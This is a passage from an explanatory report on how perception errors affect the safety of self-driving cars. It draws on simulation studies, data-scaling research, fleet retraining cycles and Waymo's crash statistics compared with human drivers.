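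The study also reports that the injected errors cut the average closest distance to another vehicle from 8.6 to 7.0 metres, but this result is doubtful. The distance fell by 1.6 metres even when the error probability was 1%. At that setting, about 99% of the runs in the permanent group contained no injected error, so something else must have differed between the baseline and injection runs. The collision results look more reliable, because the odds of a collision did not change significantly at 1% or 5% and rose to 8.5 times the baseline at 50%. The comparison of permanent with intermittent errors is even more reliable, since both groups come from the same set of runs.

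Short, frequent errors can also be dangerous. In another of the 2020 tests, a pedestrian crossed the road in front of the car. The system detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes lost track of them and treated the next detection as a new object. As the chance of losing track approached 50% per frame, the planner could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, failed to predict their path and did not brake. Piazzoni and colleagues designed this test to reproduce the failure behind the fatal Uber crash in Tempe. They attribute the difference from the first test to geometry. A vehicle ahead is already in the car's lane, so one good detection is enough to show the danger, whereas a person stepping off the pavement is a danger only because of where they are heading.

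In the same experiments, random position errors of up to 12% in distance and 1.5 degrees in direction hardly affected safety. With a pedestrian standing in the middle of the road, Apollo failed even when its perception was perfect, because the fault was in its planner.

### Losing the vehicle ahead for less than a second

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, tested two simpler controllers, adaptive cruise control (which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead) and automatic emergency braking. Without injected errors, the simulated car had no collisions while following another vehicle on a motorway. When it lost track of the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision.

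Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, a longer delay than the gap alone would suggest. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as new and started assessing the hazard again.

That is a large part of the time available, because the emergency brake engaged only when the car was 1.2 seconds from a collision. If the car then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the hardest braking in the error-free runs, it can avoid hitting a vehicle it is approaching at up to 14.4 metres per second. If it starts braking 0.6 seconds later, the limit is only 7.2 metres per second.

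The 27.3% result is far above the one or two in 10,000 that Popov and colleagues assumed for late recognition, though these runs probably involved more difficult moments than an average hazard on the road. The exact percentage deserves some caution because the paper does not report how many runs contained errors, or how far beyond 0.4 seconds the gaps went. It also reports emergency braking in 6.1% of the error-free runs, even though the brake was set to engage at 1.2 seconds to a collision and the time to a collision in those runs never fell below 1.6 seconds.

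When the researchers made the car slow down whenever its detections became unstable, the collision rate fell from 27.3% to 9.4%, even though the perception errors were the same. The average journey took 6.8% longer.

False alarms instead caused unnecessary emergency braking. A phantom vehicle triggered it in 41.8% of motorway runs, and in most of these cases the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Requiring three consecutive detections before emergency braking removed 63.7% of the false stops but added the filtering delay described earlier.

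Flickering detections were harmful even when each error was small. When detections switched on and off between frames, the car alternated between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs.

### How many frames a car needs

A car can tolerate losing most of its frames if the loss is evenly spread. In *Zhuyi*, Hsiao, Hari and colleagues (2022) ran an Nvidia driving system through nine simulated scenarios. They reduced the number of frames it processed from 30 a second to as few as one, and recorded the lowest rate at which it still avoided a collision.

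| Scenario | Car's speed (mph) | Lowest safe rate (frames per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary obstacle | 20 | 2 |
| The same, at higher speed | 40 | 6 |
| Another vehicle cuts in close ahead | 60 | 3 |
| The same, on a curve | 40 | 3 |
| Five other scenarios | 40–70 | below 1 |

Zhuyi is a program that calculates the longest safe delay for each vehicle around the car and converts the shortest of these delays into a frame rate for each camera. Its estimates were always higher than the lowest safe rate in the simulations. At the most demanding moment, they totaled 32 frames a second for three cameras, or 36% of the 90 frames a second that the system would normally process. In the other scenarios, the share was as low as 3%.

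This result is consistent with the danger of losing sight of a vehicle for 0.4 seconds. A car that processes six frames a second instead of 30 skips 80% of its frames, but it still gets a new view every 0.17 seconds, and the vehicle ahead is normally visible in each one. At 30 frames a second, a 0.4-second gap removes only 12 frames, or 0.7% of a minute's driving, but because those frames are consecutive, the car goes more than twice as long without seeing the vehicle.

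The 0.4-second limit is not universal either. In one of the five easier scenarios, the Nvidia car was following another vehicle at 70 miles an hour, 50 metres (about 1.6 seconds) behind. When the vehicle ahead braked to a standstill, the car avoided it with only one frame a second. The controllers in the 2025 experiment followed slightly further behind, at 1.8 seconds, but crashed after much shorter gaps in detection. How long a car can miss an object without crashing therefore depends partly on its planner and tracker.

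The necessary frame rate also rises steeply at short range. For an obstacle 100 metres away, Zhuyi never required more than five frames a second when the car could still avoid a collision. At 30 metres, some combinations of speeds required more than 15, and at others no frame rate could have prevented the crash.

Zhuyi allows for the time a tracker takes to confirm an object, which Hsiao and colleagues set at five frames. At six frames a second, the car's total reaction time in the model is about 0.83 seconds. A car going 40 miles an hour travels 15 metres in that time. The model does not yet include detection errors, and a detector that misses a vehicle in half its frames would need a higher frame rate.

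A developer can save computing power by processing only part of each image. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tests the planner with hypothetical objects to find where an object would change the planner's decision, and runs the detector there. In a simulation of 155 routes, this method braked hard needlessly least often and missed the fewest occasions when braking was necessary. According to the paper, the experiment measures braking behaviour, not driving safety.

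### Errors measured with real sensors

Invented errors can show what a planner tolerates but not which errors a real detector makes, so Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) fitted the error model in *PEM* to data. They ran Apollo's perception software on the nuScenes recordings and compared its output with the labels. They estimated how likely objects were to disappear from the output and to reappear, with separate probabilities for different positions around the car and for four levels of visibility. The model also includes errors in distance and direction.

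The researchers made three versions, one for a front camera, one for lidar and one for all the sensors together, and ran each 500 times in three simulated scenarios. The camera version could not drive safely when a pedestrian stepped into the road. It detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two versions, but its estimate of the pedestrian's position was so inaccurate that the planner did not predict the collision. Comparing detection rates would not have shown this difference. The result also limits the earlier finding that position errors hardly matter, which was based on smaller errors that varied randomly around the true position.

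When the car followed a slow vehicle, the camera version was safe in 38.4% of runs. All three versions were safer when the slow vehicle and the pedestrian were combined in one scenario, because the car drove more slowly behind the other vehicle. These results apply to one front camera with Apollo's software and are weak evidence about cars with many cameras and newer networks.

The model has a realistic source but is poorly suited to studying short gaps in detection. The nuScenes labels are half a second apart, so the data cannot directly show how often a detector loses an object for 0.2 or 0.4 seconds between labels. In the motorway experiment, gaps of about this length were enough to cause collisions.

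Galloway (2023), in *Assessing Effects of Object Detection Performance on Simulated Crash Outcomes*, used US crash data to choose common types of intersection collision. A car with cameras and lidar then drove through these situations on a closed road in Virginia, while satellite positioning recorded the other vehicle's true position. Finally, he simulated crashes, once with the true position and once with the position the car had measured, and compared the predicted injuries.

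The measured errors changed the predicted risk of injury, mainly by changing the direction of the impact force. The size of the effect depended on the type of crash and on whether the car only braked or also steered. Most injection experiments measure only the number of collisions, so they would not detect an error that turns a mild crash into a serious one. However, Galloway's track tests covered only a few planned situations and cannot show how often such errors occur in ordinary traffic.

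### Driving networks without an object list

The experiments on misses and phantoms require an object list that researchers can edit. An *end-to-end driving network* converts sensor data directly into a planned path or steering commands and may never produce such a list, in which case its miss rate is undefined. If the car drives towards a pedestrian, researchers cannot tell from the output whether the network failed to detect the person or detected them and chose a bad path. Some networks also output the objects they detect, but the path may not depend on that output.

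Testers can still change the scene and check whether the path changes, for example by running the same scene with and without a pedestrian in the road. If the car drives the same way in both, it has in effect missed the pedestrian, whatever happened inside the network. Such tests need realistic images of events that never happened. *NeuroNCAP*, by Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, describes a simulator built for this purpose, which learns from recorded sensor data and can rearrange a real scene into a dangerous one. These tests measure collisions, distances and completed routes instead of recall and precision.

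The quality of the images can affect these results more than the network does. *RECAST* (2026) tested one camera-based planner with two methods of drawing the other vehicles against the same background. The planner avoided a collision in 22.2% of runs with one method and 63.0% with the other, a difference of 41 percentage points (95% interval 26 to 56).

A recording shows each vehicle from only some sides, so when the simulated car leaves the original path, the software has to draw views that no camera recorded. A badly drawn vehicle acts as an accidental injected error, and testers may blame the network for it. The higher score doesn't prove that the second method is realistic, since only a comparison with real driving could establish that.

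*AETHER* (2026), another simulator built from recordings, is designed to limit this problem by identifying the moments when its results are trustworthy. Those moments made up 78% of the total, and the car's heading was the most common reason for excluding the others. Only 64% of the collisions that were the car's fault happened at trusted moments, so the rest cannot be confidently attributed to the planner.

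### Whether the errors and the traffic are realistic

A two-state chain gives a missed object the same chance of reappearing in every frame, however long it has been missing. This may be reasonable for a pedestrian briefly in shadow, but not for a kind of object that the detector never recognises. A chain fitted to average data will produce too few long misses, which cause most harm in the experiments.

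The 2023 model also treats each object separately, so it does not reproduce glare that hides several vehicles at once. It only alters objects that exist, so it cannot create phantom ones, and it can represent fog or rain only if the original recordings contain them. Piazzoni and colleagues consider an error model valid only if the car behaves with it as it would with the real perception system. Checking this for a model based on real data would require physical tests. An easier check, which they regard as less effective, is to confirm that the simulated errors match the real ones in size and distribution.

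Other road users are just as hard to simulate. Many simulators replay recorded vehicles, which follow their original paths whatever the self-driving car does. If the car slows down earlier than the original driver did, the vehicle behind will simply drive into it. *AETHER* measured the effect by running four planners both with replayed vehicles and with simulated ones that react:

| Collisions in 656 episodes | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
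|---|---|---|
| Not the car's fault | 195 | 9 |
| The car's fault | 113 | 139 |

Replayed traffic more than doubled total collisions. Nearly all of the extra collisions were rear-end crashes, and few followed hard braking. The number of collisions that were the car's fault did not change significantly, and the four planners ranked in the same order with both kinds of traffic. A developer could therefore use either method to compare planners, but would get very different estimates of how often the planners crash.

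False alarms are especially hard to assess in this way, because the danger comes from the vehicle behind. If that vehicle's driver is replayed from a recording, it never brakes in response to the car ahead, and if the driver is simulated, it may brake more reliably than a real person would. In the 2025 motorway experiment, phantom vehicles caused no collisions, but the gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds in 38.7% of the runs with false braking. The number of those runs that would have ended in crashes depends on how quickly real drivers react, and *AETHER* did not test whether its reactive traffic responds as they do.

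## How training on many examples of an object improves perception

Extra sensors, filters and cautious planning limit the harm that perception errors cause. Developers reduce the errors themselves mostly by training the detector on more examples.

A detector's neural network contains millions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a program runs the network on a labelled example, measures how far the output is from the label, and changes the weights slightly to shrink the difference. After many such steps, the network can detect objects that were not in its training data if they resemble some that were.

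### Why variety matters more than the number of frames

A network trained only on cyclists seen from the side in daylight might learn to recognise them by their two round wheels. From behind, a bicycle is a thin upright line, and at night only a red lamp may be visible. If the training data include those views, relying on two visible wheels produces large errors, and training adjusts the weights to use cues that work from more angles. Examples at different distances matter for the same reason, since a pedestrian 80 metres away is only an eighth as tall in the image as one 10 metres away. Examples of people half hidden behind parked cars help the network respond to a head and shoulders alone.

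Ten seconds of video at ten frames a second gives 100 images of a cyclist, but most of them show nearly the same view. Statistics offers a rough guide to what they are worth. If any two of *n* measurements have a correlation of ρ, together they tell us as much about an average as

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent measurements. With a correlation of 0.9, the 100 frames are worth 1.1 independent ones. Training a network is not the same as estimating an average, but the comparison explains why 100 cyclists from separate drives are far more useful than 100 frames of one.

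Li and colleagues applied this idea when they trained Waymo's detector. They drew one training example at a time from each ten-second recording. Each example consisted of a random frame and three earlier ones, and they left out the other frames.

In *More Camera Frames, Better Driving?*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained several driving networks on the same scenes, with between 2 and 20 frames a second, and measured how far the predicted path was from the real one over three seconds. On nuScenes, a small network called E2EDriver had an average error of 1.19 metres with 2 frames a second and 1.18 metres with 12. It did better with 6 (1.10 metres), but 4 and 8 frames were no better than 2. AutoVLA, a network with about three billion weights, improved from 1.50 to 0.86 metres.

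Training on more frames also meant more training steps, which could explain AutoVLA's gain. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained it on 2 frames a second for five times as long, matching the number of steps used at 10 frames a second. It scored 77.9% on a planning test, compared with 81.1% at 10 frames a second. So the extra frames contain some new information, perhaps about motion, but a small network may be unable to use it. These networks predict paths, and results for a detector could differ.

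### The power law between data and error

In many areas of machine learning, error falls with the amount of training data roughly according to a power law:

error = *a* × *N*^(−*b*)

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *a* is a constant, and the exponent *b* determines how quickly the error falls. If *b* is 0.3, ten times as much data multiplies the error by 10^(−0.3), or 0.50, so each halving needs ten times as much data as the one before. To cut the error a thousandfold, a developer needs 1,000^(1/0.3), or 10¹⁰, times the data.

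| Exponent (*b*) | Error left after 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63% | 32 times | 10¹⁵ times |
| 0.3 | 50% | 10 times | 10¹⁰ times |
| 0.4 | 40% | 5.7 times | 3 × 10⁷ times |
| 0.5 | 32% | 4 times | 10⁶ times |

Collecting 10¹⁰ times the 169,000 hours of driving behind Waymo's detector would take a million cars about 190,000 years of non-stop driving.

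Safety can improve faster than the per-frame error rate. If misses were independent from frame to frame, halving the miss rate from 10% to 5% would make ten misses in a row about 1,000 times rarer. But if the detector never recognises one object in a thousand, as in the earlier example, halving its other misses would leave the probability of ten misses in a row at about 0.001.

### Exponents measured in driving studies

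Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a simple Nvidia network on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. The network predicts the car's path from camera images, and its error is the distance between the predicted and the actual position after three seconds. With the error at 16 hours set to 1, the best fit was

error = 0.543 + 1.358 × hours^(−0.396)

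The exponent of about 0.4 is less encouraging than it looks because it applies only to the part of the error above the constant 0.543. At 8,192 hours the formula gives an error of 0.581, so unlimited data would reduce the error by only about another 7%. By the paper's estimate, an improvement of 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, 3% would take 29,000, and 5% would take 273,000. Even these figures may be too low, because an earlier fit, using data up to 2,048 hours, predicted that the network would need 4,793 hours to reach an error that actually took 8,192.

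The constant depends partly on the network. A version with a larger image-processing part reached the same error with about 3,000 hours of data, 63% less than the smaller version needed. Error also fell more slowly for lane changes, which made up 3% of the data, than for staying in lane, with exponents of 0.35 and 0.41 respectively.

Naumann and colleagues also had the network drive in a simulator, on two motorway routes with little traffic. The average distance the car travelled before leaving the road stopped improving at about one kilometre, after 256 hours of training data. They attribute this partly to imitation learning. The network learned from human drivers who rarely drifted out of position, so it had few examples of how to recover from its own small errors.

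Waymo obtained a more favourable result in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which used 447,000 hours of driving to train networks that predict how road users will move and plan the car's path. Failures in simulation fell as a power law of the computing power used in training, again with a constant that more computing did not remove. The paper's exponents imply that the best use of ten times as much computing is a network about 4.3 times as large, trained on 2.8 times as many examples.

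A failure in this test could be a collision or driving much faster or slower than the human driver had. Fewer failures may therefore partly reflect closer imitation of that driver. The networks received lists of objects from an existing perception system, so the study does not show how perception itself improves. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that information lost between perception and prediction contributes to the constant.

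The best evidence for perception comes from the Waymo detector. Li and colleagues found that more data always lowered the training loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) for every size of network they tried. But the gains shrank faster than a power law would predict. They attribute this to mistakes in the machine-made labels and to the repetitiveness of driving, since even separate recordings often show much the same thing.

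Label quality made a large difference. A smaller version of the detector scored 66.8 when trained only on the 798 recordings in the public Waymo dataset. Training it first on 50 million machine-labelled examples raised the score to 71.5, and adding 600,000 recordings labelled by people raised it to 75.7. The human labels added almost as much as the machine labels, with about one eightieth as many recordings. The order of training may have influenced this comparison, since the human labels came second.

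### The fleet learning cycle

A company with cars on the road can collect examples of the objects its detector gets wrong, instead of recording more driving at random. The cycle has six steps:

1. **Detect a likely failure.** Waymo uses a program called the Critic to search driving logs for poor decisions, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Passengers and local residents also report problems.
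2. **Retrieve similar scenes.** One missed object is rarely enough to train on, so developers search their recordings for more. *VLMine* (2024) describes a search in which a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, assigns keywords to camera images. Uncommon keywords point to rare objects.
3. **Label them.** Programs label most of the data, and people handle the difficult cases. In *DriveFoundry* (2026), reviewers may also correct the labelling program or its rules, so that the same mistake does not recur.
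4. **Retrain the network** on a mixture of old and new examples.
5. **Test for regressions.** Developers check that the new version handles the failed scenes and still handles the scenes that the old version got right.
6. **Deploy the new version** to the whole fleet.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the same sequence and says it allows the company to "systematically address the long tail of driving scenarios". The *long tail* is the many kinds of object and situation that are each rare but together come up often. Neither account reports how much a cycle improved detection.

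### Finding failures without labels

The first step is difficult because the car has no signal that it has missed something. *Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) presented an early solution, which looks for disagreements between similar images. If a detector finds a car in one frame but not in the next, a tracker can estimate where the car should be. If the detector reports nothing there, it may have missed the car. The same comparison works between the left and right images of a stereo camera.

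Some disagreements are harmless, such as when a tracker follows an object that isn't there, so a second program decided which were real misses. It used about a dozen clues, including the suspected object's size, position and overlap with other detections. The researchers trained the whole system on images from a video game and tested it on KITTI, a set of real driving recordings from Germany. With the best of three detectors, the average precision for finding missed cars was 0.94, compared with 0.87 when they counted every disagreement as a miss. Comparing frames produced 1,335 suspected misses and comparing stereo images produced 1,509, but only 493 were in both lists, so the two comparisons complemented each other.

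The method relies on disagreement between frames or between cameras, so it cannot find an object that the detector misses in every frame from both cameras. These long misses cause the most harm in simulation.

Retraining on the discovered misses was also difficult because standard training treats any unlabelled part of an image as background. If the search finds one missed car in an image but overlooks another, retraining on that image teaches the network to ignore the second car. Ramanagopal and colleagues left this problem to later work.

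*Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Waymo, describes a way to label every object in a scene. People label the rare objects, and a program that works well on common objects labels the rest.

To find the rare objects, the researchers used the values that the detector's network computes for each object it reports. A second network learned how common each pattern of values was, and the researchers sent the objects with the least common patterns to the human labellers. This search also starts from the detector's output, so it too misses objects that the detector never reports.

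### Rare objects and hard objects

Jiang and colleagues distinguish rare objects from hard ones. A detector may fail on an unusually shaped vehicle because the training data contained few like it, and more examples will help. It may also fail on an ordinary car because another vehicle hides most of it. More examples will not help much in that case, because the sensors capture too little of the car.

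A common way to find useful training examples is to run several detectors and pick the objects they disagree on, but this finds objects that are hard to see as well as rare ones. The Waymo researchers ran five detectors, then removed every object that was more than 50 metres away or had 200 or fewer lidar points. Most of the remaining objects were rare and clearly visible.

Machine labels are weakest on these objects. On common vehicles, a detector trained mostly on machine labels matched one trained entirely on human labels. On rare ones, such as very large vehicles, its average precision was 43.6%, compared with 60.2% for the detector trained on human labels. The overall score barely reflected this gap. After people labelled the rarest 3% of the remaining data, performance on rare objects rose by 31%, which closed most of the gap.

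This helps explain why a power law fitted to average error can be misleading. Collecting data at random mostly adds examples of common objects, which the detector already identifies accurately. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an earlier study by Zheng and colleagues that also found that adding rare scenarios improved driving more than adding random ones.

### How often a fleet meets a rare object

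Waymo (2026) reported in March that its cars drive more than four million miles a week without a human driver. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gave a similar rate in October, 50 million miles a quarter. If an object appears once per million miles, a fleet driving four million miles a week meets it about four times a week, while a motorist who drives 12,500 miles a year would meet it about once in 80 years.

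| Object appears once in | Fleet driving 4 million miles a week | Motorist driving 12,500 miles a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 4 times a week | once in 80 years |
| 100 million miles | about twice a year | once in 8,000 years |
| 10 billion miles | once in 48 years | once in 800,000 years |

The fleet's main advantage is that one car's encounter with an object can improve the next version of the software in every car, whereas a motorist's experience helps only that motorist. But a person who has never seen an overturned truck will usually still recognise it as something to avoid. A detector may need many examples to do the same, and the fleet supplies them only if somebody notices and saves the encounters.

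Driver-assistance systems cover more miles. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) puts Tesla's total at over nine billion miles with a human supervising. Even that distance would include, on average, fewer than one encounter with an object that appears once every ten billion miles.

### Learning between versions and learning while driving

In this cycle, the network's weights change only when the company releases a new version, so a car that misses an unusual trailer on Monday will probably miss the same trailer on Tuesday. The tracker's growing confidence during a single approach, described earlier, does not change the weights. Waymo checks safety-relevant updates against twelve acceptance criteria before releasing them, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025). Its later changes to how its cars respond to school buses were also software updates.

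A car could in principle adjust its network's weights as it drives, but it would lack reliable labels. If it missed a pedestrian, it would have no correct output to learn from. Validation would also become much harder. Each car would soon be running a slightly different network, so hours of safe driving with one would be weak evidence about another, and developers would have no fixed version to test for regressions.

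The other difficulty is *forgetting*. A network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so training it on a new task can change weights that an old task depends on. Engineers usually address this by mixing old examples with the new ones, which is easy in a data centre but harder in a car with limited storage.

Training between versions can cause forgetting too, but developers can measure it before release. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained two driving networks first to avoid pedestrians who step out from behind a parked vehicle, then to stop at stop signs. They mixed in ordinary driving data throughout and rejected any version whose error on ordinary driving rose by more than 10%.

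Both networks largely kept what they had learned about pedestrians, but they learned to handle stop signs less well than networks trained on stop signs alone. AutoVLA stopped before the line in 60% of the test scenes, compared with 90% when it skipped the pedestrian training. ReCogDrive stopped in 36%, compared with 67%. Protecting the old skill therefore did not solve the whole problem, because the networks then had more trouble learning the new one.

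### Synthetic examples

Developers can also create examples of situations their cars have not encountered. Luo and colleagues built three-dimensional models of 140 scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset and inserted a parked vehicle with a pedestrian behind it. The pedestrian came into view when the car was between 1.1 and 2 seconds from a collision. They also made a version of each scene with the parked vehicle but no pedestrian, to teach the network when to keep going.

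After each of five rounds of training, the researchers measured the failure rate at four levels of difficulty and created new scenes for each level in proportion to its failure rate. If the rates were 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, the hardest level would get 40% of the new scenes and the easiest 10%. With the same amount of training, this method led to 10.1% fewer collisions than the best alternative they tried.

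| | Before training | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive: test scenes without a predicted collision | 39.0% | 76.5% |
| AutoVLA: test scenes without a predicted collision | 26.1% | 57.9% |
| ReCogDrive in a real car: safe passages | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The networks braked unnecessarily in at most 1.3% of the scenes without a pedestrian. When the researchers left pedestrian-free scenes out of the training data, the share of test scenes without a collision rose to 94.4%. It rose only because the network braked whether or not anyone was there, so a developer who counted only collisions would have chosen the worse version.

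These gains are not clear evidence of better perception. Both networks learned to slow down before reaching the parked vehicle, but training did little to improve their braking once the pedestrian appeared. They seem to have learned to associate parked vehicles with hidden pedestrians, which is useful but different from recognising a person sooner. The real-car test is also very small. If the training had made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable about one time in ten.

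*CorrectAD* (2025) automates more of the process. One program analyses the failures and describes the missing data, a second generates matching driving video, and the network then trains on the old and new data together. As with the simulators described earlier, the network can learn to recognise the flaws in badly drawn objects instead of the objects themselves.

### Whether the long tail outruns data collection

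Critics of this approach argue that a fleet can never collect examples of every rare object. Public benchmarks have tended to hide this problem. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) points out that they focus on a few common classes and neglect others, such as debris and pushchairs, that a car must still detect.

The problem is more serious when the rare encounters are spread across more kinds of object. Suppose a car meets something unusual once every 10,000 miles, so that a fleet driving 200 million miles has about 20,000 unusual encounters. If there are 10,000 kinds of unusual object, each appearing once per 100 million miles, the fleet will have met 86% of the kinds at least once. If there are a million kinds, each appearing once per 10 billion miles, it will have met only 2%, and nearly every future encounter will involve something new.

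A developer can use the Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, to gauge which world is closer to reality. The chance that the next encounter involves a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of encounters. This is about 14% in the first world and 98% in the second. None of the companies' accounts gives such a figure. Even in the first world, a network that needs many examples would be hard to train, because the fleet would take almost 50 years to see each kind 100 times.

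Waymo partly accepts the objection. Its 2026 article says that finding every edge case on the road is impossible, and proposes testing some of the rarest events in simulation first. But developers can only simulate events that they have thought of or that a program has generated.

Vision-language models train on huge collections of images and text from outside driving, so they may recognise a burning car or a fallen tree even if the fleet has never recorded one. Waymo uses one, trained with Google's Gemini, alongside its faster perception network. In the company's example, a vehicle is on fire beside a clear lane. The other sensors detect a drivable lane, but the vision-language model can prompt the car to turn around or take a different route.

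This example shows what such a model can contribute, but not how often it succeeds. Waymo also says that these models respond too slowly to control a moving car and do not judge positions and distances well enough without other inputs. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo executive warned that even the best models, with trillions of parameters, hallucinate, and that a car cannot "hit refresh".

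The results of Luo and colleagues are a further reason for caution. AutoVLA and ReCogDrive contain pretrained vision-language models with about three and two billion weights. Before the extra training, they planned paths that would hit the hidden pedestrian in most test scenes, and they stopped before the line at stop signs in only 10% and 0% of cases. A model trained on images from the internet should be familiar with stop signs, so the more likely explanation is that the networks had not learned to connect what they recognised with how they should drive. Liu and colleagues also found that, on ordinary scenes, a compact network predicted the car's path more accurately than AutoVLA on all three of their datasets.

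Neither study measured how well a vision-language model detects unfamiliar objects, so the claim that pretraining solves the long-tail problem remains largely untested on the road. The case for using these models during training is stronger. In a search like the one in *VLMine*, there is plenty of time to process each image, and a hallucinated keyword wastes a few seconds of a labeller's time instead of causing a crash.

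## What crash statistics from driverless fleets show

The experiments described so far test a detector, a planner or a simulated car. Robotaxi fleets have now driven far enough on public roads for researchers to compare the crashes of complete driving systems with those of human drivers. Nearly all of this evidence concerns Waymo, because other operators publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive without a person at the wheel.

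### Waymo's figures through June 2026

Waymo counts *rider-only miles*, which are miles its cars drive on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle, with or without a passenger. The newest release as of late November 2026, which Waymo announced in September, covers 271.3 million of these miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected from human drivers | Difference |
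|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |

The crash counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. Chance cannot explain the gap between Waymo's count and the benchmark, even though three crashes is a small number. A count of three is consistent with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over this distance, so if the benchmark is right, the true reduction in serious crashes is probably between 85% and 99%.

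### How the comparison works

Since 2021, a federal order from NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, including very minor ones. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes with other vehicles or fixed objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. Human drivers rarely report such contacts, so the comparison between Waymo and human drivers focuses on injuries and airbag deployments, which both sets of records capture better.

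The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses and leaves out freeways, where the company has driven little.

The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, and rates also vary within each county. Waymo therefore weights the human crash rate in each area by the miles its own cars drive there. If a fleet drives 80% of its miles in a district where people have six injury crashes per million miles and 20% in one where they have two, its benchmark is 5.2 per million miles.

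Waymo also corrects for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, by dividing the recorded number by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark would be 2.56 instead of 3.77, and the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The serious-injury and airbag benchmarks have no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

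Crash rates for human drivers and driverless fleets also have to count the same thing. US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so the second figure is the right comparison.

### Which crashes the cars avoid

The reduction in injury crashes varies by type:

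| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Intersections account for almost half of the avoided crashes. Front-to-rear crashes show the smallest improvement and make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

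In a two-vehicle rear-end crash, one vehicle strikes and the other is struck. A car that never hit the vehicle ahead, but was hit from behind as often as before, would therefore have 50% fewer of these crashes. Waymo's 48% reduction is close to that. This suggests that its cars rarely fail to detect a vehicle in front of them, and that better perception can do little to prevent crashes in which a driver behind them fails to stop.

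False alarms might still add to the number of crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 Waymo crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light. A couple of others may have involved phantom braking. In one, the Waymo had stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed.

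### Crashes per hour and the proposed targets

Converting these rates into hours requires assuming an average speed. At 20 miles an hour, which is plausible for city streets with frequent stops, 271.3 million miles is about 13.6 million hours.

| Assumed average speed | Hours per serious-injury crash, Waymo | Hours per serious-injury crash, human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 9.0 million | 470,000 |
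| 20 mph | 4.5 million | 230,000 |
| 30 mph | 3.0 million | 160,000 |

At all three speeds, Waymo's rate falls between the targets of 10⁶ and 10⁷ hours that Oboril and colleagues proposed as 10 to 100 times better than a human driver. At 20 miles an hour, the statistical uncertainty range is 1.5 to 22 million hours, so the fleet meets the lower target but may not meet the higher one.

Those targets came from German motorways, where cars travel much farther in an hour. Measured per mile, the fleet's lead over the German baseline falls from about 35 times to 11 times. The local benchmark, which gives a ratio of about 19, is the better comparison.

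Crash statistics from driverless fleets cannot confirm that a car meets Mobileye's 2017 target of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. At 20 miles an hour, the required test would have to cover more than 200 times the distance in Waymo's release.

### Why the rates do not reveal perception errors

It is hard to estimate from these crashes how many objects the cars miss, because most of the crashes contain no information about what the car perceived. Waymo's figures include every crash with its cars, whoever was at fault. In 72 of the 78 crashes in the Understanding AI review, someone else hit the Waymo, and in two more nothing touched it.

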